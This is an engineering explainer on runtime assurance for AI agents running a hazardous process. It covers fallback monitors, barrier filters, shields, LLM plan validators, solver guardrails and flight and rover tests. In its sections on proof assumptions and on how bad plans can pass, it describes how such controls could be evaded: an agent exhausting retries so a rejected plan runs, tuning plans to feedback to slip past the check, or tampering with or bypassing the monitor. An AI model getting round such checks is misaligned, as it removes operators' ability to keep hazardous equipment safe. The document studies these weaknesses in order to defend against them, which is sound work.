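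The quality of the agent still matters when a simpler controller can take over. F3269 warns designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design. Suppose the takeover fails 1 time in 100. If the agent needed it ten times a year, the vessel would overheat 0.1 times a year, which is the most the owner allows. At one takeover a week, the vessel would overheat about once every two years.

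### The states from which the fallback can recover

A process can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes could stop it in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that is within the limits now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which a given controller can keep the process within them forever. For a fallback controller, the safe set contains the states from which it can still recover.

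For the vessel, the state consists of the temperature *T* and the rate *r* at which it is rising. Suppose that after the fallback cuts the heat, the contents go on warming at the same rate for 3 minutes and then stop. The fallback can recover if

*T* + 3*r* ≤ 180.

| Temperature | Rate of rise | Peak after the heat is cut | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | 2 °C/min | 176 °C | Yes |
| 170 °C | 4 °C/min | 182 °C | No |
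| 176 °C | 1 °C/min | 179 °C | Yes |
| 178 °C | 1 °C/min | 181 °C | No |

The vessel is in more danger at 170 °C and rising fast than at 176 °C and rising slowly, which a monitor that looked only at the temperature would miss. Once the vessel has left the recoverable set, the fallback will be too late whenever it starts. The switch therefore has to act while the vessel is still inside, and the monitor has to look ahead. At each check it goes through four steps:

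1. It reads the temperature and the rate of rise.
2. It calculates where the agent's command would take the vessel by the next check.
3. It tests whether the fallback could still recover from there.
4. If so, the switch passes the command on. If not, the fallback takes over now.

Suppose the vessel is at 172 °C, and the monitor checks every half minute and cautiously assumes that extra heat acts at once. If the agent's command keeps the rise at 2 °C a minute, the vessel will be at 173 °C at the next check and could peak at 179 °C, so the monitor allows the command. If the command would increase the rise to 3 °C a minute, the vessel would be at 173.5 °C and could peak at 182.5 °C, so the fallback takes over. Every allowed command leaves the vessel in a state from which the fallback can recover, and the next check starts from there. This argument is the whole proof, and it doesn't depend on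 how the agent chooses its commands.

The size of the recoverable set depends on the fallback. If the plant had emergency cooling that stopped the rise in one minute, the condition would be *T* + *r* ≤ 180, and the vessel could then recover from 170 °C at 4 °C a minute. An owner who wants to give the agent more room should therefore improve the fallback, because improving the agent does not enlarge the set.

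For a vessel with two variables, an engineer can work out the set in advance and store it as a formula. This becomes impractical for complicated systems, so the monitor can instead simulate the fallback at every check. Auto GCAS, for example, predicts the path of its own pull-up and acts when that path, with a buffer, would meet the ground. Errors in the measurements or the model distort longer forecasts more. Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulation also allows the fallback itself to be unproven. A complicated program may propose a recovery, and the monitor accepts it only after checking that it ends somewhere safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed.

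The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If the agent regains control as soon as the vessel cools to 172.9 °C, it may push the temperature straight back up, and the heater will switch back and forth until it wears out. F3269 tells designers to prevent this. They can return control only below, say, 165 °C, or wait until a person has looked into the cause and switched the agent back on. Waiting for a person is usually better on a hazardous vessel, because whatever made the agent overheat the contents is probably still there.

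### Altering the command and leaving the agent in charge

A switch is abrupt. Up to the threshold the agent has full control, and beyond it none. A gentler method changes each command just enough to keep it safe and otherwise leaves the agent in charge. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the vessel the simplest choice is the remaining margin, *h* = 180 − *T*. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

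d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a constant that the designer picks. In words, the margin may shrink each minute by no more than a fixed fraction of what is left. Since *h* falls as fast as *T* rises, this is the same as

d*T*/d*t* ≤ α(180 − *T*).

With α = 0.2 per minute, the vessel may warm by at most 2 °C a minute at 170 °C and 1 °C a minute at 175 °C. At 175 °C, the filter passes the agent's command unchanged if it is for 0.5 °C a minute, but reduces a command for 1.5 °C a minute to 1 °C a minute, the nearest permitted value. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) applies the same principle to a spacecraft, with a filter that changes commands only when safety requires it.

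Even an agent that always requests the maximum cannot reach 180 °C under this rule. The margin below the limit shrinks as *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), so a vessel that starts at 170 °C reaches 176.3 °C after five minutes, 178.6 °C after ten and 179.8 °C after twenty.

The value of α determines how late and how hard the filter intervenes. The sliding speed limit derived earlier for the vessel is this condition with α = 1/3 per minute and an allowance for sensor error. The fallback cannot support a larger α. At α = 0.5, the filter would permit 5 °C a minute at 170 °C, and if the heat then had to be cut, the contents would peak at 185 °C.

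These figures assume a perfect thermometer and a heater that responds instantly. If the thermometer may read 1 °C too low, the filter has to add 1 °C to every reading. If a command also takes 3 minutes to work, the filter has to use the temperature the vessel could reach in that time, which is the reading plus 1 °C plus three times the current rise per minute.

| Reading | Present rise | Permitted rise, ideal case | With sensor error | With sensor error and delay |
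|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 °C | 4 °C/min | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 170 °C | 2 °C/min | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 173 °C | 2 °C/min | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 175 °C | 1 °C/min | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Delay restricts the agent far more than sensor error does. In the third row the permitted rise is zero, so the filter reaches the same 173 °C as the fixed limit, but gradually, because it has been slowing the heating since 160 °C or earlier.

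The condition restrains the agent only if the command affects the rate at which *h* changes. Hobbs and colleagues show that the condition fails for a vehicle when *h* is the distance to an obstacle and the command sets the acceleration, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only later. The same problem arises with a heater that has to warm an oil jacket before it warms the contents. In such cases the designer has to include the rate in the function, for instance as *h* = 180 − *T* − 3*r*, which is zero exactly at the edge of the recoverable set.

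When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a vehicle accelerating towards a barrier, the switch jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter eased off and stayed slightly further away. The filter requires more computation because it must solve a small optimisation problem at every step. A relay and a thermometer can cut the heat at 173 °C, but the filter is software and could contain errors. It would be sensible to fit the vessel with both, using the filter to correct the agent's routine excesses and the relay as a backup.

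### Shielding discrete actions

Some commands have no rate to reduce, as when an agent either opens a valve or leaves it shut. For such actions, the equivalent of a filter is a shield, which blocks or replaces any action that leads towards danger. Hobbs and colleagues use the word mainly for reinforcement learning, where a shield keeps the program from making dangerous errors while it learns.

Suppose each dose of reagent heats the contents by 10 °C and the plant needs an hour to remove that heat. At 165 °C, one dose is acceptable because it brings the vessel to 175 °C, but a second within the hour would bring it to 185 °C. A shield that checks only one dose ahead would allow the first and block the second. This fails if the dosing pump always delivers two doses once started, because starting the pump is then the dangerous action, even though the first dose does no harm.

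Designers deal with this by working backwards. They mark every unsafe state, then every state from which the agent could no longer avoid one, and repeat until they find no new states. The shield blocks any action that leads into a marked state, such as starting the pump at 165 °C. This method needs a complete list of states, and such lists grow quickly. Twelve valves that can each be open or shut have 4,096 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. The shield also checks each action as it comes, rather than checking a whole plan before the agent starts.

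### What the proof assumes

If the vessel starts in the recoverable set and the monitor or filter works as designed, the temperature never exceeds 180 °C, whatever the agent does. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds for any primary controller. It is much stronger than the protection an ordinary safeguard gives, which an agent will probably get past with enough attempts. If an agent sends 1,200 dangerous commands to a proven filter, the filter replaces each one with a safe command, so repetition does not help the agent unless it can undermine one of the assumptions.

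The first assumption is that the model is accurate. Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. For example, if dirt in the heater jacket keeps the contents warming for 5 minutes after the heat is cut, a vessel at 173 °C and rising by 2 °C a minute will peak at 183 °C, although the monitor calculates 179 °C. The usual remedy is to prove safety for a range of behaviour, though the proof doesn't cover anything outside that range. If unknown disturbances can add up to 0.5 °C a minute, the filter subtracts that amount from every permitted rise. At a reading of 175 °C, with the sensor error included, the agent may then add only 0.3 °C a minute.

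At a reading of 178 °C, the same subtraction gives −0.3 °C a minute, so the vessel has to be cooling. If the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no command satisfies the condition and the optimisation has no solution. A designer has to show in advance that a permitted command exists in every state the vessel can reach, and provide a backup in case the calculation still fails.

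Accurate sensor readings are harder to guarantee. F3269 requires its input manager to check data for values outside the possible range and for changes that contradict known behaviour. A thermometer whose reading jumps 20 degrees in a second would fail these checks, and so would one stuck at 168 °C while the heater runs at full power. One that drifts by a tenth of a degree a week would probably pass. The standard also suggests comparing several sensors, which catches the drift as long as they do not drift together.

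Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the monitor. Sha calls this "protection" and lists it first among the properties designers have to verify, followed by timely execution and whether the simple component works correctly despite faults. Nagarajan and colleagues add that bad data from the unproven part must not corrupt the monitor either. On the vessel, the agent's command passes through the switch, so if a malformed command crashed the switch, the proof would no longer hold, even though the switch's program was unchanged. The monitor also needs a different thermometer from the shutdown system to keep the two layers independent.

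F3269 limits the proof to conditions covered by at least one monitor and at least one fallback. If the vessel's monitor works during cleaning but nobody has shown that cutting the heat is safe with solvent inside, cleaning is not covered, and the standard does not permit running the agent then.

### Choosing a safe state

This approach requires a safe state that the fallback controller can reach. For a car, that state is being stopped, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a drone capable of vertical landing can also come to rest. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback might fly a circle clear of terrain and other traffic. A spacecraft might settle into an orbit that keeps it a safe distance from its neighbour without using its engines.

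Such states are only temporary. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, and then a person or a controller has to land it, which is much harder than circling. A fallback for an aircraft therefore needs a second stage, and the proof has to cover either the whole flight to the runway or the flight up to a handover to a person who can get it there.

Sometimes the best available state is a controlled loss. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German cargo drone project in which a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated one. This is acceptable because nobody is on board and the ground below is empty. In another of their examples, a machine-learning autopilot for light aircraft, the first fallback is automatic and the second is the human pilot. They also note that test programmes for autonomous aircraft have long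 used a safety pilot as a catch-all fallback. F3269 allows a person in that role, although nobody can prove that a pilot will act correctly, as they can for a relay.

Cutting the heat in a chemical plant is often safe, but if the vessel cools halfway through a reaction, unreacted reagent may build up and react all at once when somebody reheats it. Stopping is even worse for an essential service. A town's waterworks cannot turn off the chlorine, or the water, whenever an agent misbehaves. Its fallback controller would have to keep dosing, perhaps at a fixed ratio to the flow, and the safe state would be simpler operation at somewhat higher cost.

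Whether a safe state is available also determines what should happen when the monitor itself has a fault. If the vessel's thermometer fails, the fallback should cut the heat, because losing a batch is better than an explosion. Auto GCAS follows the opposite rule and must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

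Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the more urgent threat first and may cross the boundary while climbing. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but costs considerably more to develop. The vessel's designers would face the same choice if its fallback cooled the contents by adding cold water when the vessel was nearly full.

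### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of this arrangement used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported that four organisations had flown different AI agents in it, with a safety pilot on board to take control if anything went wrong. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The programme went from installing the first agents to a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in less than a year.

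That dogfight took place in September 2023. The team had started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in a little over a second. According to Flying, the agents followed all the training rules. DefenseScoop (2024) mentions clear avenues of fire among the requirements.

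Kohler says the safety pilots never used their switch during the dogfights, but that claim does not cover all 21 flights. According to Aerospace America, the Air Force and DARPA did not disclose how often the agents won. Even if no pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the true intervention rate could be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The result is good evidence that the agents could fly well, but rather weak evidence that they would always do so.

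The tests show the architecture's practical benefit more clearly. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting the team change an agent after one flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. No certification process could examine a neural network that quickly, but the team could skip that examination because the aircraft's safety did not depend on it.

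Raytheon announced a new radar for the X-62 VISTA in December 2025. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School ran two programmes on the aircraft at once, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). In one, agents steered using live data from an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) and D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) both report 27 interceptions of a real T-38 jet in eight flights. Earlier tests had typically used simulated sensor data, so this was a step towards the noisy inputs that a monitor would also have to handle.

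The other programme is closer to runtime assurance. It tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, and put an outside supplier's agent on board. The release gives no figures on how often the rules had to intervene. All the test flights carry a safety pilot, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, so a human remains the last fallback.

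### The cost of needless takeovers

A monitor that intervenes too readily can be as dangerous as one that intervenes too late, because people turn it off. The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first among their requirements, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

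To find out when an intervention is welcome, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. They also gave pilots a second mode with smaller buffers for low flying, and an off switch, which increased their trust.

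The vessel's owner can estimate the cost of false alarms in the same spirit. A monitor that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If a bad reading triggers a needless takeover in 1 check out of 100,000, the agent loses control about five times a year, or some 50 times for every real overheating. Suppose the staff get tired of spoilt batches and bypass the monitor for a tenth of the time. A monitor that fails 1 time in 100 when it is on now fails

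0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

of the time, nearly eleven times as often. Making its electronics more reliable would hardly help.

Lowering the threshold causes more takeovers if the agent works best near it. At 170 °C the vessel would have three more degrees of margin, but an agent that saves the most fuel at 171 °C would trigger a takeover in every batch. Installing three thermometers and requiring two to agree is a better option. If their errors are independent, false takeovers from bad readings become rare enough for the owner to ignore, and the threshold can stay at its calculated value. A barrier filter also helps because it reduces an excessive command without stopping the batch.

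A pilot who disables Auto GCAS knowingly risks his own life. An agent has no such stake, so it must have no access to the vessel's bypass. Staff may need the bypass for maintenance, but using it should also disconnect the agent from the heater. The relay can enforce this if it is wired to pass only the fallback's commands whenever the monitor isn't working.

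## Can an agent's planned actions be checked before they are carried out?

The monitor on the vessel tests each heating command as it arrives. But an agent may plan a whole sequence, such as cutting the reagent feed, opening the cooling valve and restoring the feed an hour later, and the damage may come from the last step. A validator is a program that checks the language model's plan against rules or a simulation before any step is carried out, and the plan runs only if it passes.

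Engineers have tried this arrangement on simulated chemical plants, a laboratory heater and a rover on Mars. The vessel's owner needs to know what share of bad plans it would stop.

### From fault to action

Suppose dirt builds up in the vessel's cooling jacket while a reaction is producing heat. The contents are at 165 °C and rising by 2 °C a minute. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, describe a design for faults of this kind. On the vessel it would work roughly like this:

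1. A monitoring program compares the readings with their normal ranges and reports a fouled jacket. It uses statistics or fixed rules and needs no language model.
2. A language model receives the fault, together with facts about the plant such as which valves exist and which limits apply. It picks a state to aim for, here continued running at a lower rate.
3. A second language-model agent turns this aim into commands, for example to cut the reagent feed by 30% and lower the heating target to 150 °C.
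4. A rule check confirms that the valves exist, that every value is in its permitted range and that the plan respects the interlocks. An interlock is a built-in condition on an action, such as no feed unless the stirrer is running.
5. A digital twin, a simulation that the plant's readings keep up to date, starts from the vessel's present state with the fouled jacket and runs the plan forward.
6. An ordinary program tests the simulated result. The temperature has to stay within its limits, for instance, and the recovery must not take too long.
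7. If the plan passes, the plant's ordinary controllers carry it out. If it fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again.
8. If no plan passes before the retries or the time run out, the fallback takes over.

The rule check and the simulation catch different mistakes. A rule check would reject a command to a pump that doesn't exist or a target of 500 °C. It would pass a target of 140 °C, and only the simulation would show if the fouled jacket could no longer remove enough heat to get there. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that rule checks take almost no time, so the designer can allow many retries, but simulations are slower and allow only a few. They recommend telling the model which limit the plan broke, by how much and on which piece of equipment, because a bare rejection gives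 it little information for correcting the plan.

Their tutorial also says that a plant should use a table of faults and responses instead of a language model if the table already covers the problem. The model is worth using when somebody would otherwise have to interpret a fault that the designers had not listed, or decide which of several goals to give up.

### Results from simulated plants and a laboratory heater

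Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested the design on two simulated plants. The first copies a laboratory unit in Hamburg and has four tanks that fill and empty in a fixed order. Its faults were a blockage, a leak, a weakened pump, a failed pump and a faulty sensor. The second is a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket. Its faults were a fouled jacket, a weakened pump and a cooling valve stuck nearly shut. The researchers tested each model on each fault ten times.

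| Simulated plant | Model | Successful runs | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks, five faults | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 of 50 | 33 s |
| Mixing tanks, five faults | GPT-4o-mini | 41 of 50 | 42 s |
| Reactor, three faults | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 | 52 s |
| Reactor, three faults | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 | 43 s |

Vyas and colleagues give totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60 for the mixing tanks, but five faults with ten runs each make only 50 runs. The other ten were probably runs without a fault, which the table above leaves out. At the reactor, a "failure" includes every run in which the language model used up its five retries and the fallback took over, even though the plant may have been safe in those runs.

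The researchers chose small models for speed and cost, so these rates are weak evidence of how well a stronger model would do. The types of error are more informative. GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed, but it switched on extra ones. With the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations were wrong because it kept starting the main pump after the planning step had chosen a route around it. On a hazardous plant, an extra action is usually worse than an omission, since an omission often leaves the plant's state unchanged.

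The recovery rates reported for the mixing tanks allow an estimate of how the agents would have done without the validator. They imply that the validator sent back at least one proposal in about 45 of GPT-4o-mini's 50 runs with a fault, and that retries then succeeded in about 36 of those runs. Without the check, about five of the 50 runs would have finished without a wrong command, instead of 41. The difference is large, although a wrong command is not necessarily dangerous and each run involved several decisions. GPT-4.1-mini needed no corrections on the mixing tanks. The same estimate can't be made for the reactor because its recovery rates do not fit its success counts.

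Retries help only if the model can use the feedback. With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, typically after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four, and none of the six runs that needed a retry recovered.

An earlier experiment measured the first attempt directly. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, drew up random maps of operating states and asked models for a permitted route from a faulty state to normal operation. There were ten sizes of map, from 4 states to 25, with 20 maps of each. Averaged over the sizes, the results were:

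| Model | First route valid | Valid within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 53% | 61% |

The small LLaMA model often repeated routes it was instructed to avoid. Conventional search software always finds the shortest route through such a map, so the test supports the use of the validator more than the use of the language model.

Vyas and Mercangöz also ran the only one of these experiments that used real equipment. They used GPT-3.5 to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. Its average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a standard feedback controller. An answer took 34 seconds on average and 73 at worst, compared with an average of 12 seconds on the digital twin. They attribute the difference to the heaters running during retries. By the time the model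 revised its proposal, the temperatures no longer matched the readings it had been given, which led to more retries.

If no proposal passed within the allowed number of attempts, the heater experiment applied the best one available. That is harmless on a heater drawing a fraction of a watt, but on the vessel it would mean the validator could no longer block a plan, because the agent could get a rejected plan carried out by failing enough times.

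The same experiment shows that the simulation has to be separate from the language model, because the model's own forecasts were too inaccurate to check its plans. When it forecast the heaters' temperature itself, it predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, while the physical equations gave 0.5. In one of its worked answers, it ignored heat losses. For a heater, overestimating the temperature is the more cautious error.

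None of this measures how often a plan passes the check and then fails on the plant, which matters most for safety. In the two-plant study, the plant was also simulated, so the tests could not reveal differences between the simulator and real equipment. Timing was also a limitation in one run. As the reactor's jacket fouled, the cooling valve opened to its limit, but the temperature still rose above the normal safety threshold before the agent's plan reduced the feed and brought it down. On the heated vessel, the shutdown system might already have acted by then.

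### Claude's routes for a Mars rover

NASA used a validator on a real machine in December 2025, when its Perseverance rover made two drives planned by an AI model. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, worked with Anthropic and its Claude models, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. Claude used the same images and data as human planners to place waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions.

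Buntz (2026), citing NASA, reports in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, 456 metres in all. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* puts the path at about 400 metres. According to Buntz, Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and wrote the waypoints in the same command language that human planners use.

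Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the quantities a spacecraft reports about itself. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic reports that the engineers made minor changes to Claude's plan.

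A single simulated drive can produce all half a million variables, so they don't amount to half a million separate tests. They show in great detail how the rover would respond to the commands on the modeled terrain, but not whether that terrain is right. A photograph from orbit may not reveal how soft the ground is, and in 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, sank into soft soil and never got out.

Perseverance's onboard driving software was another safeguard against this. It examines the ground as the rover moves, and Jalopnik's *Mars Rover Can't Escape AI Even On A Whole Separate Planet* mentions that the rover deviated slightly from the planned routes because of what it measured on the way. The plan was thus simulated on Earth first, and the onboard controller could then correct it during the drive.

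Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. NASA seems to be cautious too. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) described the agency in August as still testing the AI planning tool. The drives do show that the procedure is practical, and Buntz reports that the engineers estimate it halves the time needed to plan a route.

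### Time to check

Few tasks suit a validator as well as driving a Mars rover does. A radio signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer the rover live and have to send it a finished plan. A parked rover loses little by waiting for a simulation, and the ground stays much the same while the operators check the plan.

The vessel keeps heating while the validator works. By the earlier formula, the fallback has to act at 173 °C if the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute. Starting from 165 °C, that leaves 4 minutes for planning. If the temperature is rising by 4 °C a minute, the fallback has to act at 167 °C, which leaves half a minute.

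| Temperature now | Rate of rise | Fallback must act at | Time left for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 1 °C/min | 176 °C | 26 min |
| 165 °C | 2 °C/min | 173 °C | 4 min |
| 165 °C | 4 °C/min | 167 °C | 30 s |

The agents in the reactor simulation took 43 to 52 seconds on average, so a similar agent could probably handle the first two cases but would be too late in the third. The owner should plan with the longest times, because an agent takes longer than average when the model needs several retries. Most of the delay comes from outside the language model. In the mixing-tank runs, the model produced a plan or a set of commands in two or three seconds, and the rest of the time went on repeated steps, looking up plant data, simulation and retries. A faster model would therefore shorten the wait only a little.

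The deadline should not depend on the agent's own clock. The monitor described earlier can take control at its threshold whether or not the planning has finished, and any plan that arrives afterwards should be void. Routine changes don't have this time pressure. If an agent proposes a new heating recipe for tomorrow, a simulation of it can run all night.

### Proofs and certificates

A simulation tests one predicted future, and some researchers want a stronger guarantee. Proof-carrying code, a 1997 idea from computer security, requires whoever supplies an untrusted program to also supply a mathematical proof that the program obeys the host's safety rules. The host only has to check the proof, which is easier than finding one.

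*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to agents without relying on the agent to write the proof. The agent has to state its action in a fixed format, which ordinary software translates into logic. A program called a solver then checks whether the present state, the action and the safety rules can all be true together. If they can't, the system blocks the action.

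Suppose a rule limits the reagent in each batch to 50 kg and the vessel already holds 45 kg. A request for 10 kg more would bring the total to 55 kg, so the solver finds a contradiction with the limit. Splitting the request into ten smaller doses would not get the agent past the limit, because the state includes the running total.

The proof goes step by step, like the one for the vessel's monitor. The system starts in a state that satisfies the rules, a blocked action leaves that state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to another state that satisfies them. So no sequence of actions, of any length, can break a rule.

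In a simulated money-transfer task, the solver made the right decision every time and took 0.44 milliseconds on average. A language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds and was right in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations. The solver's perfect score is unsurprising, since the rules it enforced defined the right answer. The variation in accuracy between judge models is a good reason not to use a second language model as the vessel's validator.

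For a physical plant, the check should be changed so that the solver searches for an outcome that breaks a rule and allows the action only if there is none. As it stands, the solver checks whether the action and the rules can all hold together, and the proof assumes that each action has exactly one outcome. In a vessel, the outcome is uncertain. If the contents are at 172 °C, the limit is 180 °C, and an action will heat them by 5 to 9 °C, a solver that looks for one acceptable outcome would allow the action because 177 °C is within the limit, even though the contents could reach 181 °C.

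Certificates are meant to ensure that the action carried out is the one that somebody checked. In the cloud system described earlier, each certificate also contains a digital fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision and the version of the rules in force. If the rules change or an emergency begins, the operators can cancel every outstanding certificate at once. On the vessel, this would prevent an approval given under one product's recipe from being used after the plant had switched to another product.

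The guarantee covers whether the procedure was followed, so an action with a valid certificate can still be unsafe. He and Yu had three engineers label 500 proposed changes and ran each change through a prototype five times, with simulated targets. The prototype's rate of unsafe admissions, which are approvals that violated the safety policy or what people intended, was 0.4%. If the same rate applied to the vessel's 288 adjustments a day, about one unsafe adjustment would get through each day. The rate would probably be lower for routine heating than for the mixture of risky changes in the test.

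| Check | What a pass establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The plan stayed within limits in the simulated case | The state, the fault and the model match the plant |
| Solver | The action breaks none of the written rules | The rules cover the hazards, the formatted action describes everything that will happen, and the agent can neither change nor bypass the solver |
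| Certificate | The approved change is the one being made, and the approval is still valid | The equipment obeys only the broker, the signing key is secret, and the evidence and policy are right |

Simulation is the only one of these checks that covers the physics of the vessel, and the only one that doesn't provide a proof. A proof about the vessel's temperature would also need a model of how the vessel heats, so it would depend on the same assumptions as the simulation.

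### How a bad plan can pass

The rules may be incomplete. Wu and colleagues concede that their system proves the absence of violations of written rules, "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors". Suppose the vessel's rules limit temperature, pressure and level, and an agent proposes stopping the stirrer to save power. The plan breaks no rule. Simple reactor models assume that the contents are perfectly mixed, so the simulation might show nothing wrong either. Both checks could therefore miss the danger that unreacted reagent collects in one place and reacts all at once when the stirrer restarts.

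A validator can also work from the same wrong information as the agent. In Vyas and colleagues' design, the planner and the validator both draw on one database of plant knowledge. If that database lists a valve as closing on power failure when it actually opens, the planner will base its plan on the error and the validator will approve the plan. This is another common-cause failure, so the limits that prevent injury should come to the validator from a separate source, such as the engineers' original safety study.

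The check depends on a correct diagnosis as much as on the database, because the simulation runs with whatever fault the monitoring program has reported. If the program reports a weak pump when the real problem is a fouled jacket, the validator will test the plan against the wrong fault. Vyas and colleagues did not include locating the fault in their experiments, and they acknowledge that a digital twin cannot test a plan against a fault that nobody has modelled. Yet unfamiliar faults are the main reason to use a language model there, since engineers could often have written the responses to modelled faults in advance.

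One remedy is to simulate a range of plants instead of one. Suppose a plan gives the following peaks, depending on how much of its normal cooling the jacket still provides:

| Cooling still available | Simulated peak |
|---|---|
| 100% | 172 °C |
| 80% | 175 °C |
| 60% | 181 °C |

A validator that assumed 80% would accept the plan, while one that required the plan to pass in every case down to 60% would reject it. The second validator needs three simulations instead of one and needlessly rejects more plans. Its range also has to be wide enough, and the owner can judge that only from measurements on the real jacket.

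A correct verdict can go out of date. If planning takes 50 seconds and the vessel is warming by 2 °C a minute, it will be 1.7 °C hotter when the plan starts than when the simulation did. The validator should start its simulation from the predicted state at the moment of action, and the plant should reject the plan if the real state is too far from that prediction. A plan that lasts an hour needs a fresh check before each step. For slow changes, the tutorial recommends comparing the real temperature with the simulated one throughout, so that if the difference grows, the plan can be stopped before it breaks a limit.

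This comparison is especially useful because approving a plan can make the ordinary monitoring less sensitive. After a plan passes, the monitoring program in *From Detection to Action* no longer treats the expected disturbances as new faults unless they violate a hard safety limit. This avoids many false alarms, but a real fault that resembles an expected disturbance could go unnoticed until it reaches the limit.

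Retries make any flaw in the validator more dangerous. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 bad plan in 100, and the agent, misunderstanding the fault, proposes six different bad plans in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06,

about six times the chance for a single plan. Detailed feedback may raise it further. An agent that learns its plan was too hot by 2 °C can lower the peak by just over 2 °C, and the new plan will pass with hardly any margin for error in the simulation. The tutorial suggests ending the retries when the same kind of failure recurs, which saves time and also limits this risk. The owner could also require a retry to pass with a wider margin than a first attempt.

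The accident target determines how good the validator has to be. The target allows the vessel to overheat at most 0.1 times a year from all causes. Suppose the agent is allowed half of that, 0.05 times a year, and proposes a plan that would overheat the vessel once a week. A validator that misses 1 in 100 of these plans would let through 0.52 a year, about ten times the agent's allowance. To meet the target, it would have to miss fewer than about 1 in 1,000. A change of model could suddenly alter this limit, because an agent that proposes twice as many dangerous plans needs a validator that misses half as large a share of them. The tutorial therefore recommends recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update.

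Engineers can test the validator without waiting for the agent to make mistakes, by writing dangerous plans on purpose and counting how many pass. If the validator rejected all of 3,000 representative dangerous plans, the owner could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of that kind. The engineers would have to use accident records, hand calculations or trials on real equipment to decide which plans are dangerous, because a test based on the validator's own simulator would leave out dangerous plans that the simulator wrongly shows to be safe.

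## Can a human supervisor stop a bad action in time?

No validator catches every dangerous plan, so plant owners usually also want a person who can stop the agent. That person can step in at three points. An operator can approve or reject each command before the heater receives it, or watch the agent act and intervene if something looks wrong. A reviewer can read the record after the agent has finished.

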